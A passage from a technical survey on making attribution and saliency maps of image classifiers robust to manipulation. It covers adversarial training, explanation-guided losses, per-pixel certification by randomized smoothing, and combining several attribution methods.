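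*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that reducing curvature indirectly makes maps about as robust as an explicit penalty does, with roughly a quarter of the training computation. The tests used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The paper notes that improving robustness often makes other things worse, such as accuracy.

Adversarial training doesn't mention maps at all, yet it gives gradient maps with fewer bright pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces this to a hidden penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If every pixel value may change by $\epsilon$, and the score is roughly linear over that range, the worst change lowers the score by

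$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Such penalties tend to push many slopes to zero. This fits the five-pixel example from the previous section, where training against small changes ruled out the network whose map marked every pixel.

Sparser maps are not always more stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* found that adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable under added image noise, but could make them less stable on a measure tied to the network's output. Smoothing the network's feature maps recovered that stability and kept most of the sparsity. Adversarial training can also greatly reduce accuracy, as it did for the robust ResNet-50 whose learned masks Bansal and colleagues found more stable.

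None of these defenses protects a regulator from a dishonest developer, who controls the training. Heo and colleagues showed that such a developer can redirect even a robust network's maps.

### When the map is stable but the region is wrong

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, point out that a map can remain stable under attack and still mark a misleading region. If a horse classifier relies on a source tag, a stable map would mark the tag reliably, and a stable map that marked the horse would be worse. They therefore want to control where the network looks as well as how much its map changes. Their loss has four parts:

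$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ compares the image with an altered copy designed to cause a wrong label. It penalises differences between the two sets of class probabilities and between the two Grad-CAM maps.
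- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$ penalises differences between the Grad-CAM map and a guide that marks where the map should be bright.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ blends two images of the same class and asks for the right label and a correspondingly blended map. It also favours maps with little total brightness.

Drawing guides by hand takes a lot of work, so Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the photograph. They argue that it captures object boundaries and other contrasts that often matter. But it marks bright areas as important and dark ones as unimportant, so for a black dog on a white floor the guide would favour the floor. Hand-labelled guides worked better. In one case, when the model was trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another, accuracy was 46.59% with the greyscale guide and 56.80% with hand-labelled guides.

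They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight sets of images, four from VLCS, a benchmark of everyday photographs, and four from wildlife cameras. The table shows accuracy on the VLCS images after an attack on the label that could change each pixel by at most 0.02.

| Images | Ordinary training (%) | Without the guide (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51 | 97.34 | 98.23 |
| LabelMe | 4.24 | 55.66 | 55.66 |
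| SUN09 | 7.04 | 55.23 | 52.19 |
| VOC2007 | 12.96 | 47.59 | 45.18 |

The predictions became much more robust, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same or rose on these four datasets. Training reportedly took 16% longer. Nearly all of the robustness gain remains without the guide, so it comes from the other terms.

The evidence that the guide improves the maps, as intended, is mixed. Chen and colleagues measured how far the class probability falls when they remove the highlighted region and when they keep only that region. The full method did better than the version without the guide on the removal measure for four of the eight sets of images, and on the keeping measure for two. They nevertheless conclude that the guide significantly improves interpretability.

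The guide term has the same form as the loss that Heo and colleagues used to manipulate maps, and at least one of their networks seemed to rely on much the same regions after the manipulation as before. So if training has pushed a map onto the object, the map is weak evidence that the network uses the object.

The 2026 experiments also provide little evidence about attacks on attribution maps. Their attacks targeted only the label, and the evidence that the maps stayed stable consists of three example photographs. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) distinguishes attacks on the prediction from attacks on the map, and trains and tests networks against both.

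### A guarantee for each pixel

All the evidence so far comes from attacks that failed, and a better attack might succeed. A certificate instead proves that no change below a certain size can alter a result. Anani and colleagues construct a certificate for each pixel using randomized smoothing, which replaces a single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the image.

1. They choose a share $K$ and turn the map into a yes-or-no map, with 1 for the top $K$% of pixels and 0 for the rest.
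2. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$ to the image 100 times and compute such a map for each copy.
3. For each pixel, they count how often it gets a 1 and how often a 0.
4. If they can be confident that one answer would win more than a share $\tau = 0.75$ of all possible votes, they certify it. Otherwise they mark the pixel as undecided. The permitted error rate is 0.1%.

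A certified answer holds for every change $\delta$ with a total length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. A basic property of Gaussian noise is that a vote share of $p$ can then fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Starting from 0.75, a change of length 0.05 can reduce the share to 0.63 at worst, and it takes a change of about 0.10 to reduce it to one half. Until then the majority can't switch.

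The proof does not depend on how the method computes its map, so it covers any attribution method. The procedure would work for learned masks too, but it would require 100 mask searches per image. In the earlier comparison of pixel-level maps, RISE had the highest certified rate and plain gradients had a rate near zero. But RISE uses 6,000 random masks per map, so certifying one image takes 600,000 runs of the network.

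The guarantee covers only changes far smaller than those in Zhang and colleagues' attacks. A change of length 0.10, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, moves each value by about 0.07 of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Smoothing may still resist larger attacks in practice.

More noise would extend the guarantee, but Anani and colleagues found that it left most methods with fewer certified pixels. Requiring a larger majority would also extend it, but when they set $\tau$ to 0.95, the certified share fell to zero for all methods. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote can't earn a certificate at that threshold. If 95% of all possible votes agreed, 100 random votes would still be unanimous 0.6% of the time, which exceeds the permitted error of 0.1%.

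A certified pixel may also be unimportant to the classifier. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient and guided backpropagation maps at the last layer of ResNet-18 instead of at the pixels, both methods produced almost the same grid pattern each time. The maps therefore had very high certified rates, but they located the object no better than chance.

The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the model. In the retrained classifier $x_1 + 10x_2$, the second pixel has the larger slope on every noisy copy, so it would get every vote and be certified as important, even though it never affects a prediction. If a developer retrained a network to show the number 42 in every map, much of the 42 might also be certifiable.

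### Checking several maps at once

When Zhang and colleagues made images to fool one attribution method, the maps from another method often looked abnormal. This suggests inspecting several maps of the same image, since manipulating one may leave traces in the others. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work in which combined explanation methods were often more robust to manipulated images.

A user can average maps from several attribution methods or look for disagreement between them. If an attacker controls one of four equally weighted maps and the others stay the same, the average moves only a quarter as far as the manipulated map. The attack may still be visible in the average, but the original highlights remain too. Comparing the maps separately makes a mismatch easier to notice, but the methods also disagree on untouched images. To avoid many false alarms, the user needs a record of how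 much the methods normally differ for that model.

An attacker who knows which methods the user will check can include them all in the loss:

$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_{m} \lambda_m \|g_m(x') - t_m\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

Each method $m$ has its own target $t_m$, so the attacker can imitate the usual differences between the maps. Each added method makes the attacker's search harder but doesn't guarantee that it will fail. When an attacker changes the model, related methods may offer hardly any extra protection. In Anders and colleagues' image experiments, the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients maps of a single retrained model all showed the 42.

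Those three methods all rely on the same kind of gradient. A combination should be harder to fool if its methods depend on different model behaviour, as a gradient map and a deletion mask do. To falsify both, a dishonest developer would have to control the gradients at ordinary photographs and also change the class probabilities on partly deleted ones. If the user keeps the choice of deletion secret, and sometimes crops or repaints a region instead of blurring it, the developer can't rely on preparing the model for one kind of altered image.
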